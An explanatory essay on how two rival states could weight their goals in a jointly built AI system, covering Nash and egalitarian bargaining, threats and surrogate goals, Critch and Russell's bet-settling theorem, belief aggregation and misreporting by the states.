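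Because that rule depends on the most each side could gain, an extreme deal that nobody would sign can change the outcome. The egalitarian rule depends on the units in which each side's utility is measured. Suppose each side's utility equals the size of its share. If A then multiplies its utilities by 10, equalizing the gains cuts A's share from 0.58 to just under 0.50.

### Which compromise people prefer

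Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the deal with the largest product or the largest sum. They asked US adults to advise a local health department choosing among three proposals, each of which affected three equally large groups, for instance by making medical visits cheaper. In one scenario, the first proposal saved the groups $51, $1 and $1, the second saved them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saved each $51. The second has the largest sum and the third has the largest product.

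The two rules rarely disagree in scenarios this simple. They disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101. Moore and colleagues presented 18 of those in four contexts each (waiting times, travel times, years of life and costs) and asked three people about every version. This gave 216 answers per condition, from 102 participants. Some participants saw only numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose areas matched the sums, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes matched the products, or both.

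| What participants saw | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 |
| Area chart | 165 of 216 | 26 of 216 |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 | 38 of 216 |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 | 24 of 216 |

People who guessed at random would have chosen each about 72 times. The product won by the widest margins when participants saw the area chart or both charts. The area chart displays the sums, so the charts probably didn't push people toward the product. Many participants seem to have struggled without charts. When both rules favoured the same proposal, they picked it in only 56 of 132 answers, compared with 100 of 132 with both charts. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that helps the worst-off group most, and to sums with a penalty for inequality.

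The language model GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum more strongly than people did. But in the simple scenarios where both rules agreed, it picked their shared choice no more often than chance unless the prompt described how to calculate the product. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

For rivals, the study supports only part of Nash's rule. It shows that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing, but the participants were outsiders with no stake in the result. All the groups also had the same size and the same fallback, so the study does not show whether people think a state should get more because it would probably win a race.

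### Fair-minded bargainers who can't agree

Even if both states sincerely want a fair deal, they can disagree about which rule is fair. In the square-root example, each state could invoke a respectable principle that favours it. A could argue for equal gains, which would give it 0.78, while B could argue for equal weights, which would give it 0.71.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when companies separately train AI systems to bargain for them. In one of its games, two players choose between two options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first option is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 2 to each. The utilitarian rule favours the first option because its total is higher, while the egalitarian rule favours the second. The Nash rule favours a fair coin toss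 between them, which is worth 3 and 1.5 on average. If each player insists on a different rule, both can end up with nothing.

The researchers trained agents with learning methods that usually produce cooperation, then paired agents that hadn't trained together. In games with one obvious form of cooperation, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs cooperated well. In games like the one above, they did somewhat worse even when both agents had learned the same notion of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. In a more complex game, some agents treated a partner's different notion of fairness as cheating and punished it.

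Stastny and colleagues then built agents that each accepted a set of rules and tried another rule from the set when their partner was following a different one. In the simple game, coordination failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. But the flexible agents were easy to exploit. An agent that accepted either the utilitarian rule or one that penalized inequality always ended up with the inequality rule if its partner accepted nothing else. Similarly, a state that announces it is open to several fair rules gives its rival a reason to insist on one of them.

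A and B are in a better position than those agents because they can talk before they build anything. In the square-root example, either state could gain at most 0.09 by getting its favourite rule in the table instead of its least favourite, but if they failed to agree, A would lose at least 0.23 and B at least 0.30. Both would therefore do much better by tossing a coin between two rules than by failing to agree. Even without a coin, requiring the rule to treat both sides alike excludes the worst demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), where the second player would prefer (1, 11) but no impartial rule would select it.

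### A bargain that rewards arming

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all start from what each side would get without a deal. A state can therefore improve its terms by improving its fallback before the talks begin. When a share is worth its size, A's share under the Nash solution is

0.5 + (d_A − d_B) / 2

Suppose B raises its chance of winning a disaster-free race from 0.4 to 0.5. Each state now expects 0.40 from racing, so the Nash split is even and B's share rises from 0.42 to 0.50. B would be willing to spend up to 0.08 on the extra chips and engineers needed to improve its odds, even if it never intended to race. This spending does not increase the total the states divide.

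A can respond in kind. Suppose that arming costs a state 0.03 and moves the odds by 10 percentage points in its favour, unless the other state arms too. After paying the cost, the states would end up with these amounts:

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A 0.58, B 0.42 | A 0.50, B 0.47 |
| A arms | A 0.63, B 0.34 | A 0.55, B 0.39 |

Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. When both arm, the odds are unchanged and each has wasted 0.03. The prospect of a bargain thus creates a prisoner's dilemma. A deal meant to end a race could speed it up in the months or years before anyone signs.

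### Threats

In his 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither bargainer could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, which is untrue of two states in a race. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargainers who can threaten each other. Each side first commits to an action it will take if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the sides then divide the gains as before. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* describes similar models that use the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule to divide the gains.

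With the linear formula, only the difference between d_A and d_B affects the split. A threat that would hurt both sides if carried out can therefore help the side that makes it, as long as it would hurt the other side more. Suppose B commits to sabotaging A's data centres if the talks fail. This would lower A's prospects from 0.48 to 0.28 and, because A would retaliate, B's from 0.32 to 0.27. B's share in the deal rises from 0.42 to 0.495, even though no sabotage takes place. B can also gain by making the race more dangerous for everyone. If it cuts so many corners that the chance of disaster rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the disagreement point falls to 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, and B's share rises from 0.42 to 0.45.

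The theory's weakness is that a state might not want to carry out a threat that would also hurt itself once talks have failed. Nash assumed that both sides were bound by what they had announced. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives his solution a stronger justification and extends it to parties that deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. In that setting, it is much easier to explain why a party would carry out a threat. Rival states deal with each other repeatedly, so they should take threats seriously.

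Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, treats threats as a major danger to any future built on compromise between different values. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even rare threats could destroy much of the value of the future if they are carried out, since many moral views count bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. Threats that always succeed are also harmful, because scrupulous people are less likely to make them and could lose most of their resources to people who do. They doubt that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, though they say they have not studied the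 question in depth.

Rivals could try to leave extortion out of the calculation by basing the disagreement point on what each state would do for its own benefit if no bargain were possible. That would exclude the sabotage, which B has no other reason to carry out, but not B's race for AI. Many actions would be hard to classify, though, because a state that cuts corners on safety to gain leverage can claim it did so to save time.

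### Deflecting threats

Another response is to assume that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives its AI agent so that other parties threaten something the principal doesn't care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can make his agent care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

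Unlike a vow never to give in, the method doesn't make the rival worse off or require Bob to know how strong his bargaining position is. But the rival has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. The rival would also be indifferent between the two threats, so Bob might want an agent that gives in slightly less often to the harmful one.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. In each, they compared how often the model gave in to the harmless surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to an equivalent ordinary threat. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, and a three-step procedure came a close second. In that procedure, the model checked for a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the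 rewritten version in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals. A fourth method, which added fine-tuning to the rewriting step, also beat the simple prompt.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where the models could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed their behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The tests used models that have since been surpassed, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. The tests also covered only the agent that receives the threat. It is still unknown whether a hostile state would believe in a surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Even if it did, it would win the same concessions as before, so surrogate goals would limit the damage from extortion without making the weights any fairer.

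Surrogate goals are a kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the rules of a conflict that leaves no one worse off however the conflict plays out. Such a change could help rivals who disagree about what would happen without a deal, as A and B do if both are too optimistic about the race. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the example of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. A player who expects the other to swerve will turn down any compromise worth less than 5.

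In the safer version, the players first commit to actions and payments that depend on what they will write on slips of paper, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve". In the example, one player also has an option to concede, which it would never choose by itself but which raises the total available to 8. With that option and side payments, two dares leave each player with 2, a lone dare yields 5 and 3, and two swerves yield 4 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. Neither can lose from the change, even if they disagree about who would back down.

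*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related approach called renegotiation. Each party's program works out what would happen by default, and if the result would be wasteful, the programs switch to an outcome better for both.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for safe improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and found far more when the players could pay each other. But a game often has several safe improvements that favour different players, so the players have to bargain over which one to adopt, and payments tend to make that bargaining harder. The method also requires joint commitments that both sides can rely on, which rival states may lack.

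### Should power set the weights?

The compromise objective therefore depends on who would win a fight. If A's chance of winning a disaster-free race were 0.8, the Nash split would be 0.74 to 0.26, even if B had ten times as many people or far greater needs. A third state with no AI programme and no way to threaten the others would be left out of the bargaining.

Tomasik sees no way around this, but he notes that each party's own values can still give equal weight to everyone. The people of the third state would then count in the compromise objective to the extent that A or B cares about them. Tomasik gives the example of a farmer who believes in slavery. A compromise weighted by power would now be more than 99% against slavery, because its opponents are so much stronger. The same rule would have favoured slaveholders in a society they controlled.

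Unequal power also leaves more room for an even split than the Nash solution suggests. In the original example, A would accept anything above 0.48, so both states would prefer an even split to racing. They could agree to divide the capacity equally whenever both would accept that, and otherwise to get as close to equal as possible. Small changes in the odds would then not change the split, which would remove much of the reward for arming. But if A's chance of winning were 0.8, A would expect 0.64 from racing, so it would reject an even split and B could get at most 0.36.

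The states could also base the disagreement point on their strength at a date before either expected a bargain. B would then get 0.42 even if it had since raised its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5. It would still sign, because racing would be worth only 0.40 to it. If its chance rose above 0.525, racing would be worth more than 0.42, and B would demand new terms or leave.

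## When the rivals hold different beliefs

Critch and Russell worked out that when A and B disagree about how the world works, the system has to shift weight toward the principal whose prior better predicted what the system observes. A principal's *prior* is the probabilities it assigns before the system has observed anything. Shifting weight this way, called *bet-settling*, appeals to both principals in advance, but it can leave one of them with almost nothing.

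### A bet over a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before cutting it.

An even split gives each owner 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each owner then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

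A robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Let Alice's utility have weight *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). None of these scores depends on the colour, so the robot gives Alice every cake if *r* is above 2/3, gives Bob every cake if *r* is below 1/3, and splits every cake if *r* is in between.

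With a fixed weight, the colour could affect the robot's choice only by breaking a tie. At *r* = 2/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could give her the red cakes and split the green ones. Alice would expect 29, but Bob would expect only 18. Bob can never expect more than 20 at this weight, and the same limit applies to Alice at *r* = 1/3. So no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

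### The theorem

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w_A and w_B for which, at every step, it chooses the action *a* that maximizes

w_A · P_A(h) · E_A[U_A | h, a] + w_B · P_B(h) · E_B[U_B | h, a]

Here *h* is the history of everything the system has observed and done so far. P_A(h) is the probability that A's prior gave to those observations, taking the system's own actions as given. E_A[U_A | h, a] is the utility that A would expect if the system took action *a* now and then followed the rest of its policy. The terms for B are defined in the same way.

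The formula differs from an ordinary weighted sum in two ways. First, the system judges each state's prospects by that state's own beliefs, updated on what the system has seen. If A thinks a new vaccine works and B doesn't, the system assumes the vaccine works when it estimates how well a plan serves A, but not when it estimates how well the plan serves B. Second, the system multiplies each state's starting weight by the probability that state assigned to the observations so far. If the two states have the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

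With equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. The robot makes the same bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

Small disagreements need not lead to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their predicted colour, a red cake would raise Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.6, and the robot would still split the cake. Neither would want the bet, because it would be worth only 18 to each.

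### Why the weights behave like probabilities

The proof replaces the two principals with one imaginary decision problem. Before the system starts, someone tosses a coin that the system never sees, which lands heads with probability w_A and tails with probability w_B. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and A's utility function measures success. If it lands tails, B's beliefs and utility function apply instead.

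The expected utility of a policy in this problem is

w_A · E_A[U_A] + w_B · E_B[U_B]

This is the weighted sum that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes, even when the principals have different beliefs. So a policy is Pareto-optimal for A and B exactly when it is optimal for a single decision-maker facing the imaginary problem.

A single decision-maker would treat each observation as evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after history *h* is

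w_A · P_A(h) / (w_A · P_A(h) + w_B · P_B(h))

The best action maximizes the probability of heads times the expected utility under heads, plus the probability of tails times the expected utility under tails. Both probabilities have the same denominator, and removing it gives the formula in the theorem without changing which action is best. Critch and Russell apply this step backward from the last decision to the first, as one would for any problem with a single decision-maker.

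The coin links whose picture of the world is right to whose goals matter, though the two have no real connection. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world. But Alice gets more cake because Bob accepted the bet, not because she deserves it for guessing the cake's colour.

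The theorem also assumes that each principal knows the other's prior and has already taken it into account. If Bob has seen the recipe, Alice should change her mind when she hears how confident he is, instead of betting against him. Critch and Russell's result applies to whatever disagreement remains after the principals have learned from each other's beliefs in this way.

### A robot on a frozen lake

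Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simple simulation where an agent crosses a grid of icy squares. They gave the grid two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 chance of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

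In the first test, principal 1 was right. The agent set off toward goal 2, in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight moves without slipping, and it turned down toward goal 1. Principal 2's prior gave eight moves without a slip a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while principal 1's gave them 1, so those moves multiplied principal 1's relative weight by about six.

In the second test, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover, and the agent headed for goal 2. If principal 1 had allowed even a 1% chance of slipping, the first slip would have cut its relative weight to about a twentieth.

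Desai and colleagues also tracked what the losing principal would expect along the way, because a party that sees its prospects fall might be tempted to stop cooperating. At each step, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey in the world the loser believed in. In the first test, principal 2's forecast stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. In the second, principal 1's forecast collapsed after one move.

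In the experiment, the calculation worked on a small grid where the agent always knew its position and the builders knew both priors exactly. One referee for NIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, called the idea "conceptually genius" but doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough to use it. The referee also thought people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side.

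### How far the weights can move

Suppose A and B disagree about an event that the system observes repeatedly, such as whether a monthly inspection finds a violation. A puts the probability at 0.6 each time, B puts it at 0.4, and A is right. Each time the event happens, the ratio of A's weight to B's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each time it doesn't, the ratio falls by the same factor. In 100 observations, the event typically happens about 60 times and doesn't happen about 40 times, so weights that started equal end up at a ratio of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in A's favour.

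If a share *s* of the system's capacity is worth √*s* to each state, the system divides the capacity in proportion to the squares of the weights, so B's share shrinks faster than its weight.

| Observations | Typical weight of A relative to B | B's share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 58 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3,300 | 0.000009% |

The ratio depends heavily on luck. After 100 observations, it commonly falls between about 60 to 1 and 190,000 to 1, but B's weight matches or exceeds A's only about 3% of the time.

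B would still agree to this in advance, because it expects the opposite result. Suppose the system divides its capacity once, after the hundredth observation. Each state expects a utility of about 0.98 under its own prior, compared with 0.71 from a fixed even split. If A is right about the event, B's actual expected utility is only about 0.04.

These large shifts occur because A and B are each certain of one exact probability, so neither learns from the events it sees. Suppose instead that each considers every probability *p* from 0 to 1 possible. A favors high values, with a density of 2*p*, and B favors low ones, with a density of 2(1 − *p*). They start further apart than before, since A gives the first event a probability of 2/3 and B gives it 1/3. But both revise their forecasts as they observe more, and after 60 events in 100 observations the ratio of the weights is only about 1.5 to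 1. B keeps 31% of the capacity.

The states could therefore avoid most of the danger by admitting that they might be wrong. If they sincerely hold such open-minded priors, the compromise remains Pareto-optimal. If the builders impose the priors on a government that is certain of its views, that government will think it has given up a bet it would have won.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that agreement carries no moral weight when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. He called this *spurious unanimity*. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to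 bring only a little convenience. Both groups therefore want the bridge.

The cake bet has the same structure. Alice and Bob both accept it because each wants the cake and expects to get it, Alice because she thinks it will be red and Bob because he thinks it will be green. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives an example closer to rival states, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

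Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons to rank one option above another, and that people's preference for an option isn't itself such a reason. The observer has to look at why they prefer it. If they prefer it for opposing reasons, the observer has no ground for either endorsing or rejecting the choice. Such spurious agreement is common. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people who have different beliefs and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways will spuriously agree about infinitely many choices.

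A and B may be wise to sign despite this objection. Neither is an outside observer, and each can accept a bet without thinking that the other's reasons are good. But a mediator or an ally asked to guarantee the deal shouldn't treat their agreement as proof that it will benefit both. In the inspection example, each state expects a utility of 0.98, but no division of the capacity gives them a combined utility above about 1.41.

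### One belief for the whole system

Economists have proved that a joint system with one set of beliefs and one set of values, like a person's, cannot serve both principals by their own estimates, although such a system might seem easier to build and explain. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to always make Pareto-optimal choices. Under these conditions, the group has to take its beliefs from a single member, whom economists call a dictator.

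Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for a group that, like its members, must choose by expected utility. Under a weak Pareto condition and some technical restrictions, one member dictates the group's beliefs or its values, and under a stronger Pareto condition no rule works. The proofs use cases of spurious unanimity, and Mongin later noted that non-dictatorial rules become possible if the Pareto condition excludes such cases.

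Critch and Russell avoid the impossibility by evaluating plans for each principal using that principal's own beliefs and values. In the cake example, their system uses each owner's own belief about the cake's colour, and what it sees affects how much each owner's values count. A robot with one belief and one fixed ranking of the ways to divide the cake would treat red and green cakes alike, so it couldn't carry out the bet.

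The alternative is to give up the bet. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto condition only to choices on which the members' beliefs don't conflict. The group can then use a weighted average of its members' beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) also forms one belief for the group. It then scales each member's utility function from 0 to 1 and adds up the members' expected utilities under that belief. With equal weights, a robot built this way would treat red and green as equally likely and split every cake. Alice and Bob would each get 20 instead of the 27 that each expected from betting.

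The way the system averages the states' beliefs affects what it concludes from new evidence. Suppose that a satellite fails and the cause is X, Y or Z. A gives these causes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Then the system rules out X. If it averaged the two beliefs before updating, it gives Z a probability of 0.82. If it averages them after updating each one, it gives Z only 0.69. A *geometric* average, which multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, gives 0.74 whichever comes first. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group which chooses by expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition.

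Geometric averaging has a serious drawback when the members are stubborn. In the inspection example, the geometric average of 0.6 and 0.4 stays at 0.5 however many inspections the system sees. If the system instead used an ordinary average of the two states' probabilities for whole sequences of inspections, it would learn that A's theory is better. The builders could take this average once, before the system starts, and keep the weights on the two states' utilities fixed. The system would then use A's better forecasts to serve both states, and B would keep its share. By its own initial forecasts, each state would give up the difference between 0.98 and 0.71.

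Economists have also tried to avoid the impossibility by giving each party a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the impossibility still holds for a broad class of such parties. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies conditions that prevent spurious unanimity from deciding the group's choice. Under its rules, every combination of the members' possible beliefs must contribute to some belief that the group takes into account. A joint system that followed such a rule would have to consider many beliefs and would need a way to choose when they favoured different actions.

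### When a bet replaces a race

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test that separates bets from other deals between people who disagree. As usual, everyone affected must prefer the deal given their own beliefs. There must also be a single belief, which nobody has to actually hold, under which all of them would prefer it.

Their example of a deal that passes the test is an investment. Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of netting $10 million, but doesn't want to risk the $1 million it needs. Barry puts the chance at 30% and is willing to pay the $1 million in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they both put the chance at 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement. A bet between two people on the price of oil fails the test because no single probability makes both sides of it attractive.

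The cake bet also fails the test. Alice prefers it to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if that probability is below 1/3. Failing the test means only that the bet doesn't count as an improvement on the even split, not that it is forbidden.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, proposed a stricter test that requires everyone to prefer the deal under each person's actual beliefs. If Agnes secretly gave her company only a 10% chance, Barry's investment would pass the first test but fail this one, because at those odds he should expect to lose money. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the original test may be too narrow for people who don't have exact probabilities.

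For two rivals in a race, the result depends on what the bet replaces. A bet might replace something riskless, such as an even split of a cake, but a race is already a gamble on who is stronger. Suppose again that A puts its chance of winning a disaster-free race at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. They then expect 0.56 and 0.48 from racing, which add up to more than 1, so no fixed split will satisfy both.

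The states can save this deal by betting on who would have won the race. Suppose the joint system could examine both programmes and establish which would have won. It could then give that side 75% of its capacity and the other side 25%. If a share's value equals its size, A expects 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60 and B expects 0.55, so both prefer the deal to racing. The deal also passes the no-betting test. If both thought the sides were evenly matched, each would expect 0.5 from the deal and 0.4 from the race. The disagreement that made a fixed split impossible remains, but the states can settle it without risking disaster.

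This is the best case for bet-settling between rivals. It depends on evidence about the race that both sides would accept, which may be hard to find without letting each inspect the other's most secret work. Bets on unrelated matters, such as the inspections, have no similar justification. They can make the deal look better to both sides, but under any belief both could share, they add a large risk for at least one side without giving that side an expected gain in return.

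### The loser's position

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob would like to cancel the bet and split the cake. Alice has no reason to agree, since her utility would fall from 30 to 20. The policy is still Pareto-optimal, so the two can't renegotiate it in a way that benefits both. Critch and Russell acknowledge that bet-settling contracts can help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

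States could be tempted to quit early. Suppose the system redivides its capacity after each inspection. After 10 typical observations, B gets a utility of about 0.41, still more than the 0.32 it expected from the original race. After 20, it gets about 0.19. B would then want to return to the race if it could still do so on the old terms, so keeping it in the deal would require enforcement.

If the system instead divides everything after the hundredth observation, a losing government that doesn't learn might stay longer than one that does. After 50 typical observations, A's weight is 58 times B's. But B still thinks the event has a probability of 0.4, so it expects the next 50 observations to bring the weights back to about even. A more open-minded government would see that it was losing and might leave sooner, although open-minded priors would also have kept its losses smaller.

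Bet-settling also makes control over the system's observations more valuable. Observations always affect what the system does for each state, but when the weights can move, they also affect how much each state counts. If the system sits in A's territory and A maintains the sensors, A could bias the readings toward its own predictions and gain weight without changing the system's goal. B would need some control over what the system observes, as well as a promise that A would leave the goal alone.

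### Limiting the shift

The safest way to reduce the stakes is to share information before choosing the policy. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones, say 5% white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then judge whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball gives an even total a probability of only 5%, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both report 5%, both must have drawn white, so the total is even. A system that relied on either person's original belief would be confidently wrong, but both people can work out the truth once they hear each other's reports.

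Sharing information doesn't sacrifice Pareto-optimality, because the only gains that disappear are ones the parties no longer expect once they are better informed. But it may require a state to reveal its sources or its weaknesses. Critch suggests that one party might accept a lower weight in exchange for the other's information. A separate problem is that a party might misstate its beliefs to get better terms.

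Sharing information doesn't always reduce disagreement. Under the usual assumptions, public news alone can't make traders who start with the same prior want to bet against each other. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) studies people who update their beliefs in other ways. In its example, two traders each hold 5 units of a good in each of three possible states of the world. After hearing the same public information they disagree, and both prefer a trade that leaves one of them with 4.81 units in two of the states and 5.30 in the third. Two governments that read the same intelligence report could likewise disagree more afterward.

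If a disagreement remains, the states could cap the ratio of the weights or guarantee each side a minimum share. Both limits give up some Pareto-optimality, because each state, by its own prior, would expect more if the weights moved freely. The loss can be small, though. The table uses the earlier case in which the system divides its capacity once, after 100 inspections, and a share *s* is worth √*s*. The floor guarantees each state the utility it expected from the original race, 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B.

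| Rule | A's forecast for itself | B's forecast for itself | What B gets if the event happens 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay equal | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weights move freely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |
| Ratio capped at 4 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Floor at the value of racing | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

The cap lowers each state's expected utility by only about 0.02, by its own forecast, because the last few percent of the capacity add little to the winner's utility but would add far more to the loser's. The floor lowers expected utility more, especially for B, which has to guarantee A a larger minimum than A guarantees B. But under the floor, neither state ends up with less than it expected from racing.

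A badly chosen cap can remove the whole gain. In the cake example, a cap of 1.5 to 1 would keep Alice's weight from rising above 0.6, so the robot would split every cake and each owner would be back at 20. A cap of 4 to 1 would not change the bet, and Bob would still get nothing if the cake is red. The right cap therefore depends on how quickly each side's gains diminish. A floor is better for rivals who could still return to a race, because the builders can set it directly at the level below which the loser would want to leave.

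## Getting truthful reports from the principals

To weight the two states' goals, the builders have to ask each state what it wants, what it would get without a deal and what it believes. Each state knows that its answers will shape what the system does. A procedure is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting. Neither the Nash solution nor bet-settling is strategyproof.

### Three profitable lies

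In the two-issue example, A values issue 1 at 8 and issue 2 at 2, and B values issue 1 at 2 and issue 2 at 8. Suppose both states would get nothing without a deal and the system can divide an issue between them. If both report their values honestly, the Nash solution gives each state its main issue, worth 8.

A can't gain by scaling up all its numbers, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on units, but it can gain by lying about which issue matters more. If A reports 2.5 for issue 1 and 7.5 for issue 2, its concessions on issue 2 look large, and the product of the reported gains is largest when A gets all of issue 1 and a third of issue 2. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes the same tactic under the egalitarian rule, where a participant plays down what it receives and exaggerates what it concedes.

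A can also lie about its fallback. If it claims it could get 8 without a deal, the Nash solution gives it half of issue 2 as well as all of issue 1.

A principal can gain by exaggerating its confidence when the compromise works like a bet, shifting weight toward whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 0.3 while B gives it 0.1. If both report honestly and the event happens, A's weight rises to 0.75, which is too little to change who gets what. If A reports 0.5 instead, the event raises its weight to 0.83 and A wins both issues. If the event doesn't happen, A's weight falls to 0.36, but A still keeps its main issue.

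| What A does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 8 | 8 |
| Overstates the value of issue 2 | 8.67 | 5.33 |
| Claims a fallback of 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Overstates its confidence | 8.6 (by A's true beliefs) | 7.2 (by B's beliefs) |

These lies work only against an honest rival. If B also exaggerates the issue it cares less about, by reporting 7.5 for issue 1 and 2.5 for issue 2, the system gives each state the issue it values less, and each gets 2. If both claim a fallback above 8, no deal seems possible and both get nothing.

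The Nash rule limits what a liar can gain. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) proved in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that when voters use it to divide a budget among projects, no voter can more than double its utility by lying. Under three other rules, the worst-case gain grows with the number of voters or projects. In their experiments with the Nash rule, someone could profit from lying in almost every case, but never by much. The damage to others can still be large. When A overstates the value of issue 2, it gains 0.67 and B loses 2.67.

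### Learning from what the principals do

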